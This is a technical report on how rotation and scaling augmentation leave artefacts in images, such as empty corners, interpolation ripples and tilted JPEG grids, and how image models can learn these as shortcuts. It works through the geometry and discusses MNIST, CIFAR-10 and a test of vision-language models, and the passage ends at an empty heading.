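# Shortcut learning from the artefacts of rotation and scaling augmentation, and how to test for it

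## What do rotation and scaling augmentation do, and what is a shortcut?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its data. For images, a program often rotates each training picture by a random angle or scales it by a random factor. It keeps the label the same, since a rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog. This is meant to teach the model to give the right answer at any orientation and size. But the program also leaves marks on the picture, called artefacts, most obviously black corners, and a model can learn to use these instead of what the picture shows. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and ordinary test scores seldom reveal one.

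### How software turns a picture

To a computer a photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding a number for its brightness, or three numbers for red, green and blue. Every pixel has a position x = (u, v), so many steps across and so many up. An affine map sends the position x to a new position

x' = Mx + b,

where M is a two-by-two matrix and b is a shift. Straight lines stay straight under such a map and parallel lines stay parallel, though lengths and angles may change. Rotation by an angle θ about the origin is the case in which b is zero and M takes (u, v) to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ). Scaling by a factor s takes (u, v) to (su, sv). A shear, which slants the picture, is another choice of M. To turn a picture about some other point c, one sets b = c − Mc, which keeps c where it was.

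For each pixel x' of the new picture, the software works backwards to the position the value should have come from, x = M⁻¹(x' − b), and looks up the old picture there. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*, the manual for these functions in a widely used image-processing library, calls this position the "donor" pixel. Working backwards leaves no holes in the new picture, a reason also given in lecture notes from the University of Auckland. If the software carried pixels forward instead, they would land unevenly on the new grid, and some places would get none.

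The looked-up position usually falls between pixels, so the software has to interpolate, or work out a value from the neighbouring pixels. For example, suppose a photograph of 201 by 201 pixels is turned 30° anticlockwise about its central pixel, and positions are counted from that pixel. The new pixel at (50, 20) then has its source at about (53.3, −7.7). Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the pixel at (53, −8). Bilinear interpolation mixes the four surrounding pixels and gives closer ones more weight, so (53, −8) supplies about 47% of the value and (54, −7), the farthest, about 10%. Almost every pixel of the turned photograph is a slightly displaced copy or a blend, which can leave a faint pattern across the whole picture.

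At the corner, the new pixel at (100, 100) has its source at about (136.6, 36.6), which is outside the photograph because the photograph stops at 100. There is no value to copy, so the software makes one up using a rule called the fill. It may repeat the pixels at the edge, reflect the picture back on itself, or use a constant colour. OpenCV fills with a constant 0, which is black, by default. PyTorch's *RandomAffine*, which applies a random rotation, shift, scaling and shear in one step, also fills with 0 by default. In a PyTorch forum thread, *How do I fill the black or "blank" corners*, one reply recommends a white fill because the pictures in question already had a white background.

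### Why people train on turned pictures

A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so it can recognise an object fairly well after the object has moved sideways, but nothing in the usual design helps it recognise an object that has turned. In *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023) trained nine networks on upright pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on pictures rotated in two-degree steps. The networks averaged 73.0% correct on upright pictures and 50.1% over all angles. Training the same designs on randomly rotated pictures raised the average over all angles to 64.0%.

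The result was more drastic for cars, which nearly always stand on their wheels in photographs, so the training images contain hardly any tilt. On the Stanford Cars collection, the accuracy of networks trained on upright images fell from 86.7% to 16.5% when the test images were rotated, and the networks failed almost completely beyond 20° of rotation. Training on rotated images raised accuracy on rotated test images to 61.8%. Tuggener and colleagues had masked the corners of every picture, including the upright ones, leaving only a centred circle. Black corners therefore could not reveal the rotation, and the gain from augmentation in this experiment does not depend on them.

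Training on rotated pictures lowers accuracy on upright ones. On upright ImageNet pictures, three networks of the common ResNet type averaged 74.6% after upright training and 67.4% after rotated training. By the same study's estimate, rotated training is worthwhile only when at least about 30% of the pictures a model will be used on are rotated. Its proposed explanation is that the network learns the different appearances of one object separately, which makes the task harder.

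People still use augmentation because it is easy and works with any network. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes geometric changes as the most common augmentations, but warns about data in which orientation carries meaning (a 6 turned upside down is a 9). Most practitioners rotate by much less than a full turn. *Stride Independent Patching for Deep Learning* (2026) uses a fairly ordinary combination: rotation by up to 45° either way, scaling by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, small shifts and shears, and nearest-neighbour interpolation to save computing time.

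### Invariance and equivariance

People who use rotation and scaling augmentation want a classifier that is invariant to those changes. A function f is invariant to a change g of its input if f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x, where x is a whole image. For example, a classifier that is invariant to rotation will still output "dog" for a photograph of a dog if the photograph is tilted by any angle.

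In other tasks, the output should change with the input. If a model reports a picture's tilt, for example, turning the picture a further 30° should raise the answer by 30°, starting again from zero at 360°. This property is called equivariance and is written f(g(x)) = g*(f(x)), where g* is the change in the output that corresponds to the change g in the input. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* treats invariance as the special case in which g* leaves the output unchanged. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trains networks to report tilt because many systems need upright photographs before they can do further processing.

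According to the same chapter, a label's symmetries, the changes that leave the label the same, must be invertible, meaning that they can be undone without loss. Rotating an ideal image on an infinite plane meets this condition, but rotating a square photograph in software does not, because it loses the parts of the scene that leave the frame and adds black regions. "Rotation" can therefore mean either a tilt of the scene relative to the camera or an operation on a file, and a model might give steady answers under the file operation but not when the camera tilts. Genuine invariance means that the output stays the same when the scene itself turns or changes size, whether or not the image contains artefacts from the software.

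### Stars, moons and shortcuts

The usual definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper's toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position alone.

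A person would classify the pictures by shape, which is the intended rule here. But position works equally well on the training pictures, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. *Shortcuts*, the same researchers' popular version in The Gradient, says there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape when the training set-up allows both. The model's design also matters, because according to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have used position as a shortcut.

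They also cite a higher-stakes case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and then predicted pneumonia largely from the share of that hospital's patients who had it. Like black corners, the token came from the procedure that produced the image, not from the patient's lungs.

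The ordinary test missed the shortcut because its training and test pictures came from the same process. In this test, called an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"), one splits the data at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. It catches a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but it cannot catch a shortcut. If the position rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every picture the process can produce, they get the same score on every test set it produces, whatever the size. If they disagree on one picture in a hundred, their expected scores can differ by at most one percentage point. Only pictures on which the rules disagree can separate them, and to get many of those one has to change the process. Tests on data from a changed process are called out-of-distribution tests. They need a well-defined right answer, which is why Geirhos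 and colleagues rule out testing a photograph classifier on white noise.

Test data from another source may contain the same shortcut as the training data, so changing the source is not enough to test for it. The evidence is clearest for text. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined datasets that researchers use as outside tests for models trained on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Models trained on most of these datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as heavily as a SQuAD-trained model did. For images, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) likewise warns that a shortcut present in the outside test set creates a false impression of good generalisation. Even pictures from a different camera in a different country will not expose a model's reliance on black corners if the tester rotates them with the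 same function used in training.

This report uses an informal definition of a shortcut as a rule that scores well on data made like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no agreed formal definition of what makes a feature a shortcut. Its own proposal adds that the feature should be easy for a network to learn.

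### A photograph turned by 30°

For example, an augmentation program with default settings rotates a square photograph of a dog on a lawn by 30°, which leaves the image's four corners black. It rotates thousands of other pictures too, each by its own angle, and a model trains on them. The model does well at every angle on test pictures produced by the same program.

The border between the lawn and the black corner runs at 30° to the frame, so a model that has to report the tilt could measure that slope and ignore the dog. Woehrer crops the black regions away for this reason. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures) whether one photograph was a rotated copy of another. They took a similar precaution by using only multiples of 90°, which leave no blank pixels to fill.

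A shortcut is less obvious when the task is to name the animal, because the black corners look the same in rotated pictures of dogs and cats and so don't identify the animal. They do reveal that the augmentation has rotated the picture, and by how much, and a model might use that information to process the picture differently. Its good scores on rotated pictures would then depend on a signal that is missing from a photo taken with a tilted camera.

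Every image the program tilts also has black corners, so a high score on these images could mean that the model has learned to ignore the tilt or that it has learned to use the corners. Photographing the same dog with the camera held at 30° distinguishes between the two explanations, because the dog is tilted but the corners are full of grass.

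## What artefacts do rotation and scaling leave in an image?

The black corners around the dog are a border artefact, a region at the edge of the frame that the transformation leaves empty and the software then fills. Rotation and scaling also leave processing traces, faint patterns inside the picture that people seldom notice. Both kinds of artefact depend on the angle or scale factor, often so closely that one can calculate the angle or factor from them.

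### Empty corners

Suppose we rotate a square photograph with sides of length 1 about its centre by an angle θ between 0° and 90°, and keep its frame fixed. Each edge of the rotated photograph cuts across one corner of the frame, leaving four identical, empty right-angled triangles. Each triangle has its right angle at a corner of the frame and its hypotenuse along an edge of the photograph.

The edge stays at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, however far the photograph turns. The frame's corner, measured at right angles to that edge, lies s/2 from the centre, where s = sin θ + cos θ. The triangle therefore reaches a height of h = (s − 1)/2 above its longest side. The two shorter sides, which run along the frame, have lengths h/cos θ and h/sin θ. Half their product is the area of one triangle, so the four triangles together cover

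4 × h²/(2 sin θ cos θ) = (s − 1)²/(2 sin θ cos θ).

Squaring s gives s² = 1 + 2 sin θ cos θ, so the denominator equals s² − 1, or (s − 1)(s + 1). One factor cancels, and the empty share of the frame is

(s − 1)/(s + 1).

The empty area is 7.3% of the frame at 10°, 15.5% at 30° and 17.2% at 45°, then falls again. Even a 3° turn leaves 2.5% of the frame empty. If the photograph of the dog is 201 by 201 pixels, a 30° turn leaves triangles that extend about 42 pixels along one side of the frame and 74 along the other. These triangles are in the same place whichever fill is used, though the fill changes how they look.

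The frame and the photograph have the same area, so the rotation also moves 15.5% of the photograph outside the frame. Boominathan, Srinivas and Babu (2016), in *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images*, illustrate this loss by rotating an image 45° one way and then 45° back.

A single corner is enough to work out the rotation angle. After an anticlockwise turn, the triangle at the top right has a horizontal side of h/cos θ and a vertical side of h/sin θ, so dividing the horizontal side by the vertical gives tan θ. In the example, 42.5 divided by 73.6 is 0.577, the tangent of 30°. Pixels make the slanting edge jagged, but the edge is 85 pixels long, so misplacing one end by a pixel changes the calculated angle by only about 0.7°.

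The empty corners of a rotated square image determine θ exactly, but only modulo 90°, because a square covers the same area after a quarter turn. The corners look the same at 30°, 120°, 210° and 300°, so finding the full angle also requires the content of the scene. The outline of an oblong photograph repeats only after half a turn. In a frame one and a half times as wide as it is high, for example, a 90° turn leaves a third of the frame empty, in two vertical bands.

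This ambiguity hardly matters in ordinary augmentation. *Stride Independent Patching for Deep Learning* uses rotations of up to 45° in either direction, a total range of 90°, so every angle except the two extremes produces a distinct corner pattern.

Some software enlarges the frame so that none of the scene is lost. The new frame has sides of length s, and the empty share rises to 1 − 1/s², which is 46% at 30° and 50% at 45°. Most networks take pictures of a fixed size, so the enlarged frame then has to shrink, which makes the dog smaller by an amount that depends on the angle (27% at 30°). Cropping the corners away instead makes the turned picture appear zoomed in, as Boominathan and colleagues note.

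### Frames, bands and wedges

Shrinking a picture by a factor k inside its original frame leaves an empty border of equal width on all four sides. The picture covers k² of the frame's area, so the empty share is 1 − k². At k = 0.8 this is 36%, more than twice what any rotation of a square leaves. Each side of the border takes up (1 − k)/2 of the frame's width, or about 20 pixels in the 201-pixel photograph, so k can be calculated directly from the border's width.

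Enlarging an image crops it and leaves no border. At k = 1.2, the frame shows only the central 69% (1/k²) of the scene. Stretching those pixels over the whole frame makes the picture slightly soft. The finest stripes a digital picture can hold repeat every two pixels. After the enlargement they repeat every 2.4, so the new picture lacks the finest detail its grid could show. This softness indicates the amount of enlargement much less precisely than a border indicates the amount of reduction, because photographs already differ in sharpness.

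When a program both rotates and enlarges a picture, the enlargement can fill the corners that the rotation would leave empty. For a square picture turned by an angle θ between 0° and 90° and scaled by a factor k, the corners are empty only if cos θ + sin θ is greater than k. After an enlargement of 1.2, turns of up to 13° leave no empty corners, and a turn of 30° leaves 3.2% of the frame empty instead of 15.5%. Shrinking by 0.8 with the same 30° turn leaves 37% empty. Both the angle and the scale factor can be worked out from a visible slanting edge, because its slope gives the angle modulo 90° and its distance from the centre is k/2 times the frame's width.

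A shift leaves empty bands on one or two sides of the frame. Moving a picture by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height leaves an empty L-shaped area that covers 19% of the frame, and the widths of the bands give the size and direction of the shift. A shear leaves thin, empty triangles on opposite sides, which cover 5% of the frame if the top edge slides right by a tenth of the picture's width and the bottom edge slides left by the same amount.

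### What interpolation does inside the picture

Interpolation leaves traces across the whole image, so cropping the border does not remove them. The interpolation kernel determines how much each old pixel contributes to a new one. Bicubic interpolation, a common alternative to nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation, computes each new pixel from sixteen old ones and gives some of them small negative weights, which keeps edges crisper.

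The simplest trace appears when a row of pixels doubles in length. With linear interpolation, the one-dimensional form of bilinear, the brightness values 10, 20, 60 become 10, 15, 20, 40, 60. Every second pixel is exactly the average of its two neighbours. In an untouched photograph, some pixels equal this average by chance, but not every second one. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, described how scaling and rotation introduce such correlations and how a program can detect them in any part of an image. They wanted to expose forgeries, since forgers often resize or rotate an object before pasting it into a photograph.

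Rotation produces a less regular mixture of copies and averages. To see the pattern, suppose that the old picture is pure noise, with independent random values of variance σ². A new pixel that falls a fraction t of the way between two old ones gets the value (1 − t)a + tb under linear interpolation, where a and b are the old values, and its variance is

σ²[(1 − t)² + t²].

At t = 0 the new pixel is a copy of an old one and keeps the full variance. Halfway between two old pixels, it keeps half. Bilinear interpolation does this in both directions, so a pixel in the middle of four old ones keeps a quarter. The pixel at (50, 20) in the photograph rotated by 30° keeps about a third.

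Averaged over all possible sampling positions, bilinear rotation keeps four ninths of the noise variance, and it also fades the finest real detail. The average loss is much the same at most angles, but the angle changes how the sharper and softer pixels are arranged.

Mahdian and Saic, in *Blind Authentication Using Periodic Properties of Interpolation*, showed that for any kernel the variance repeats at the spacing of the old pixels. This happens because moving the looked-up position by one old pixel changes which pixels contribute, but not their weights.

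In the new picture, this repetition becomes a ripple whose direction and spacing depend on the angle. At θ = 20°, one step to the right in the new picture moves the source position 0.94 pixels across the old one. The fraction t therefore falls by 0.06 at each step and returns to its starting value after about 17 steps. One step up moves the source position 0.34 pixels across, so t returns to its starting value after about three steps. The other coordinate of the source position produces a second ripple at right angles to the first.

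A Fourier spectrum gives the strength of each repeating pattern in an image, and the ripples appear in it as isolated peaks. If we ignore the spacing of the new pixels, a rotation by θ puts the main peak at (F_x, F_y) = (cos θ, sin θ). *Rotation Angle Estimation of JPEG Compressed Image by Cyclic Spectrum Analysis* (2019) recovers the angle from this peak as arctan(F_y/F_x). A quarter turn moves each peak to the position of another, so the ripples, like the corners, give the angle only modulo 90°.

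For scaling, the spacing of the ripple depends on the factor. At k = 1.25, five new pixels cover four old ones, so the pattern repeats every five pixels. Some factors can't be told apart by spacing. Mahdian and Saic give the example of 1.5 and 3, which both produce a pattern that repeats every three pixels. A factor of 0.5 leaves no ripple if the software simply keeps every second pixel.

They tested how well a program could find the ripples left by bicubic resizing or rotation in 40 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. The program took differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppress the scene and bring out the ripples. It then added up the sizes of these differences along lines in 180 directions and searched the spectra of the sums for peaks. In uncompressed pictures it detected 22% of the rotations at 1°, 85% at 3° and all of them from 5° to 40°. It detected every enlargement of 5%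 or more. It also wrongly flagged 12% of untouched pictures, mostly because of strong textures such as regular patterns.

Mahdian and Saic report that they could estimate the angle of rotations greater than 3° with nearly 100% accuracy. *Rotation Angle Estimation of JPEG Compressed Image by Cyclic Spectrum Analysis* (2019) disputes this, stating that their method can detect a rotation but cannot measure it. The angle can still be recovered from the ripple, and Wei, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of Image Rotation Angle Using Interpolation-Related Spectral Signatures*, estimated it from the positions of the peaks. The 2019 paper describes the errors of existing methods as close to zero between 25° and 45°, but small angles are harder to estimate. At 1°, the ripple repeats only about nine times across 512 pixels, which makes it hard to separate from the scene.

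Noise and JPEG compression easily weaken the traces. When Mahdian and Saic added strong noise, their program detected at most 25% of the rotations at any angle. Saving the rotated images as JPEG files of quality 95 lowered detection at 40° from 100% to 70%. In augmentation, however, the rotated image usually goes straight from memory into the network without being saved as a JPEG first.

The strength of the ripple depends on the kernel. Halfway between old pixels in both directions, bilinear interpolation keeps 25% of the noise variance, while the common form of bicubic interpolation keeps 41%. The theoretically ideal kernel, the sinc, keeps all of it everywhere and so leaves no ripple, but in principle it needs every pixel of an infinite image. *Compression, Restoration, Re-sampling, Compressive Sensing* (2014) compared a finite version of the sinc with other methods by rotating pictures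 repeatedly, in one case through three full circles in 60 steps. Unlike the other methods, the finite sinc caused no appreciable distortion. The softness and ripples therefore come from the short, fast kernels that people use rather than from rotation itself.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which takes the least computation of all the methods, does no averaging, so the noise keeps its variance. But it repeats and skips original pixels at regular intervals and breaks smooth edges into steps. When it enlarges an image by a factor of 1.2, one pixel in every six duplicates its neighbour, and these duplicates are easy to detect from the differences between neighbouring pixels.

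Shrinking an image requires an extra step because its fine detail may not fit on the smaller grid. *New Filters for Image Interpolation and Resizing* (2023) uses a factor β to widen the kernel, so that each new pixel draws on more old ones. When an image shrinks, β must be no larger than the reduction factor. For enlargement and rotation, β stays at 1. Software that omits this step can turn the weave of a shirt into broad false stripes, a distortion called aliasing, which a person may well notice.

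### Turns and flips that copy every pixel

Rotation by 90°, 180° or 270° leaves no ripple or softness, because each new pixel takes its value from exactly one old pixel. In a quarter turn anticlockwise, for example, the new pixel (50, 20) takes its value from (20, −50), which falls exactly on an old pixel. Getreuer's *Linear Methods for Image Interpolation* states that an interpolating kernel must equal 1 at the origin and 0 at every other whole-pixel position, so the neighbours of that old pixel contribute nothing. A mirror flip also leaves no ripple or softness. Neither operation leaves an empty border around a square image, because the image still fills its frame.

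Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, trained networks to recognise how far an image had been rotated. They used only multiples of 90°, which they produced by flipping the image and swapping its rows and columns. They argue that this leaves no easily detectable artefacts, whereas changing the scale would have required resizing routines that do leave them.

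But patterns already in the photograph can still reveal a flip or a quarter turn. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. The mosaic is not always its own mirror image, and neither is the block pattern of JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into blocks eight pixels wide, starting at the top left, so a photograph 201 pixels wide has a single column left over at the right. A flip moves that column to the left and shifts every block boundary.

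Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, worked out when such processing reveals that an image was flipped. The processing leaves no sign of the flip if flipping the image beforehand gives the same picture as flipping it afterwards, but may leave one if the results differ. They applied this test to demosaicing, JPEG compression and both together, each with and without random cropping, and then trained networks to tell random noise images from their reflections. The networks succeeded or failed as the theory predicted in all six cases.

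Random cropping removed the traces that either process left on its own, but not those that the two left together. People cannot see these traces, so it is safer to say that flips and quarter turns leave "no easily detectable artefacts" than "no artefacts".

### How the JPEG grid comes to be tilted

JPEG divides a photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns. To save space, it rounds the strength of each pattern, more coarsely at lower quality settings. Because it rounds each block separately, brightness jumps slightly where blocks meet, every eight pixels. When a program opens the file, these jumps are part of the pixel values and form a grid of seams across the picture.

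The JPEG grid is regular enough to interfere with the search for interpolation ripples. Mahdian and Saic found that it puts peaks in the spectrum at multiples of one eighth, and advised ignoring peaks at those positions. But scale factors of 0.8 and 1.6 produce ripples whose peaks fall at the same positions, so the program's detection rate for them fell from 100% in uncompressed pictures to zero in JPEG files, even at quality 100.

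In their experiment the images were compressed last, so the grid was straight. A training program usually starts with JPEG files, so it rotates decoded pictures that already contain the seams. Rotating a photograph by 30° therefore tilts its grid by 30°. Woehrer points out that this pattern reveals the angle modulo 90° whatever the photograph shows, and found that networks can learn to read it. Scaling changes the distance between the seams, to 6.4 pixels when the image is scaled by a factor of 0.8 and to 9.6 pixels at a factor of 1.2.

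Cropping off the empty corners does not remove the grid, which runs through the whole picture. Saving the rotated picture as a JPEG again adds a new, straight grid that, according to Woehrer, largely overwrites the tilted one. Some of the old grid can survive, however. Kirchner and Gloe (2009) used the block artefacts of an earlier compression to help detect resampling in pictures that had since been saved as JPEGs again. The strength of the grid also depends on the photograph's history. Reducing a picture from 4,000 pixels across to 200 would put the original seams 0.4 pixels apart, too close for the new pixels to show them as a grid.

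Regular marks that turn with a picture can also come from sources other than JPEG. *Replacing DWT with DTCWT in blind image rotation angle estimation* (2021) measures rotation from a "linear pattern" in the image. It describes an earlier method of this type as especially good at small angles, where interpolation ripples are hardest to use.

The table lists the artefacts for a square picture that stays in its old frame.

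| Artefact | Where it lies | What it reveals | Can a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corners after rotation | Triangles at the four corners | The angle, modulo 90° | Yes, with a plain fill, except at very small angles |
| Empty frame after shrinking | A border of equal width on all sides | The scale factor | Yes, with a plain fill |
| Bands after a shift, wedges after a shear | One or two sides for a shift, two opposite sides for a simple shear | The size and direction of the change | Yes, with a plain fill |
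| Lost surroundings after enlargement | Around the edge of the scene | Roughly how far the picture was enlarged, if the usual framing is known | Seldom, without the original |
| Loss of fine detail | The whole picture | That resampling probably took place, and a rough idea of any enlargement | Sometimes, after a large enlargement |
| Interpolation ripples | The whole picture | The angle, modulo 90°, or the scale factor, though some factors look alike | Rarely |
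| Tilted or stretched JPEG grid | The whole picture | The angle, modulo 90°, or the scale factor | Rarely, except at low JPEG quality |
| Mirrored camera and JPEG patterns after a flip | The whole picture, sometimes most clearly at the edges | That someone flipped the picture | No |

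## Why do the artefacts matter for photographs and not for digits on a plain background?

When a program rotates a photograph of a dog on a lawn, it adds black corners that stand out against the grass. It adds the same corners to a white digit on a black background, but there they are invisible because they match the background. Researchers often test methods for handling rotation on such digits, so it matters whether the results carry over to photographs.

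### When a border disappears

Suppose an image shows an object well inside the frame, on a background of uniform brightness b that continues beyond the frame. If the object and background were rotated in front of the camera, the parts that came into view at the corners would also have brightness b. A program that rotates the image file instead and fills the empty corners with a constant c produces the same picture as the camera would if c equals b, apart from a slight blur from interpolation.

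If the fill value c differs from the background at some point along the edge, a step in brightness appears there. No constant fill can prevent this when the edge varies. A photograph with dark grass along the bottom and bright sky along the top would need two different fills, and in practice hundreds, since neighbouring pixels of grass differ too. Whether a step appears therefore depends on both the picture and the fill. A product photographed against pure white shows a step with a black fill but not with a white one.

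Most processing traces also can't form on a plain background. Interpolation weights add up to 1, so blending equal pixels gives the same value at any sampling position. Ripples can't form because a perfectly flat area has no noise to weaken. There are no JPEG seams either, because neighbouring blocks of equal brightness round to the same value. Only the strokes of the digit can carry traces, whereas a photograph has texture or sensor noise almost everywhere.

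### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, meets the condition almost perfectly. The original scans contained only pure black and pure white. Each digit was shrunk to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which added greys along the strokes, and placed in the larger frame by its centre of mass. The background has a value of exactly 0, which is also the default fill of PyTorch's *RandomRotation*, a function that rotates images by random angles. At 45°, the fill covers about 135 of the 784 pixels, and nearly all of those 135 would have been black anyway.

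The digits also stay inside the frame. If the box is centred, its farthest pixel is 13.4 pixels from the centre (9.5 times the square root of 2) and the outermost row of the frame is 13.5 pixels away, so the whole box fits at every angle. Centring by mass moves some boxes off the middle, so the end of a stroke may occasionally leave the frame. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) call the cropping of MNIST negligible because of its black border.

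CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels and tightly cropped. Sky, road, grass or part of the animal runs up to the edge. Rotating an image by 45° and filling the empty corners with black replaces about 176 of its 1,024 pixels.

Quiroga and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without random rotation by any angle, and tested each network on upright and rotated pictures. When networks trained on upright MNIST digits were tested on rotated ones, accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points. Training on rotated digits removed most of that loss and lowered accuracy on upright digits by only one or two points. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but the loss was larger. They suggest that photographs have fewer natural symmetries than digits, some of which, like 0 and 8, look much the same after certain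 turns.

On MNIST, the two tests differed in almost nothing but orientation, so the 55-point drop measures the effect of orientation, and the recovery means that the networks learned to recognise rotated digits. Rotating a photograph with a constant fill, however, both tilts the scene and adds blank corners, and either change could cause errors in a network trained on upright photographs. A network trained on rotated photographs may have learned to use the corners. Good results on rotated digits can't rule this out, because those images have no visible border to learn from.

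When a digit has a photograph behind it, whether the corners need filling depends on when the rotation happens. *Friendly Training* (2021) uses mnist-rot, an older benchmark of randomly rotated MNIST digits, and a variant that replaces the black background with patches of photographs. If a program rotates the digit before placing it on an upright patch, the patch fills the whole frame and leaves no corners to fill. Rotating the digit and patch together produces the same empty corners as in CIFAR-10.

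### Plain backgrounds on which the border still shows

Most writing is dark ink on light paper, so the default black fill doesn't match the background. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, has black strokes on a uniform white background. Rotating one of its characters with a fill of 0 adds four black triangles, which are as conspicuous as they would be on a photograph. The same happens with MNIST if it is inverted by replacing each brightness x with 1 − x. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) measured invariance to rotation on ordinary MNIST, inverted MNIST, Omniglot and greyscale CIFAR-10. It put a circular mask on every picture to keep rotation artefacts from distorting the measurement.

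A mismatch can also arise when the fill looks correct in the code. Programs usually normalise a picture before it enters a network, by subtracting the average brightness of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. For MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 0.13 and 0.31, so after normalisation a black pixel has the value −0.42 and 0 is a dark grey. PyTorch's rotation function fills with 0 by default, even on normalised pictures, so a program that normalises before rotating puts dark grey triangles on a black background. On colour photographs, the same order produces triangles in the average colour of the training data, which a person may find less obtrusive than black ones but which are just as flat.

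Scanned paper causes a subtler problem because its brightness is never uniform. Suppose that the brightness varies randomly from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, and that the fill is one grey level too bright. Nobody would notice the difference by eye. But when a picture of 201 by 201 pixels is turned by 30°, each filled triangle contains about 1,560 pixels. The average of that many pixels of paper has a standard deviation of only about 0.08 grey levels, and the error in the fill is about thirteen times that. Even a fill with exactly the right average lacks the grain of the paper around it. A network could in principle detect either difference, though this calculation doesn't show that it would.

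MNIST avoids this problem because its makers began with scans in pure black and white. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, however, adds random noise to each pixel in some of its test sets, between 0 and 0.2 in the mildest set. Adding the noise before a rotation leaves smooth black corners on a grainy background, whereas adding it afterwards covers the corners too.

### White corners in a test of vision-language models

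In the rotation test mentioned earlier, Qiu and colleagues showed vision-language models pairs of characters and pairs of photographs. The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half of the pairs (true pairs) and a rotated copy of a different picture in the other half (false pairs). Recall is the share of true pairs a model accepted, and specificity is the share of false pairs it rejected.

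The researchers filled all empty regions with white, which is invisible on Omniglot characters but visible on photographs from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject, such as dogs and guitars. The researchers acknowledge that the white regions may influence the models, so their main PACS test uses only 90°, 180° and 270°. An appendix repeats the test with angles from 10° to 90°, all of which leave white corners except 90°. The table gives recall in both tests.

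| Model | Photographs, right angles | Photographs, 10°–90° | Sketches, right angles | Sketches, 10°–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.83% | 14.82% | 4.50% | 6.73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.33% | 67.45% | 14.50% | 46.14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.50% | 4.18% | 0.83% | 5.32% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.17% | 64.27% | 5.67% | 52.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.00% | 97.86% | 84.83% | 91.59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.33% | 89.41% | 73.17% | 80.73% |

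These models date from 2025, so the scores describe that generation and not the best systems of late 2026.

Qwen3-VL-30B accepted more than twice as many true pairs of photographs in the second test as in the first. The white corners might have helped by showing that someone had rotated the picture. But the corners alone can't explain the increase, because the model rejected every false pair, and those had white corners too. If it used the corners, it must have combined them with evidence that both pictures showed the same thing.

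Its recall on sketches rose even more, from 5.67% to 52.00%. PACS sketches are line drawings, which usually have white backgrounds. If these do, the white fill is as invisible on them as on Omniglot characters, and visible corners can't explain the rise. The smaller angles may explain it, since a drawing tilted by 10° looks much more like the original than an upside-down one does. In a separate test on characters, Qiu and colleagues found that the models' vision components represented a character and its rotated copy similarly up to about 30°, and less similarly beyond that.

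In all six models, recall improved more on sketches than on photographs. If visible corners helped a lot, we would expect photographs to improve more, although GPT-5.2 had almost no room to improve on them. The models that gained most also rejected every false pair but missed many true ones. Such a model may accept many more pairs when the two pictures look only slightly more alike.

The appendix averages need some caution because the percentages fit eleven angles with 200 pictures each, not the nine the paper lists, so other angles may have entered the average. More importantly, the two tests differ in the size of the turn and the presence of corners. Only a comparison at the same angles, with and without corners, could separate the two effects. The study avoids the artefact in its main test and does not show that any model exploits it.

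In another of its experiments, where no border was visible, a simple classifier was trained to tell nine rotation angles apart from the features that four vision components computed for an Omniglot character and its rotated copy. It was right 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the component, probably mostly because of the strokes' directions. But accuracy was highest at 90°, at 99% or more for every component, and 90° is the only one of the nine angles that needs no interpolation, so the crispness of the strokes may have helped the classifier recognise it. Being at the end of the range would also make 90° easier to identify, though 10°, at the other end, reached only 86.5% to 98%.

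### Shrinking clothes and photographs

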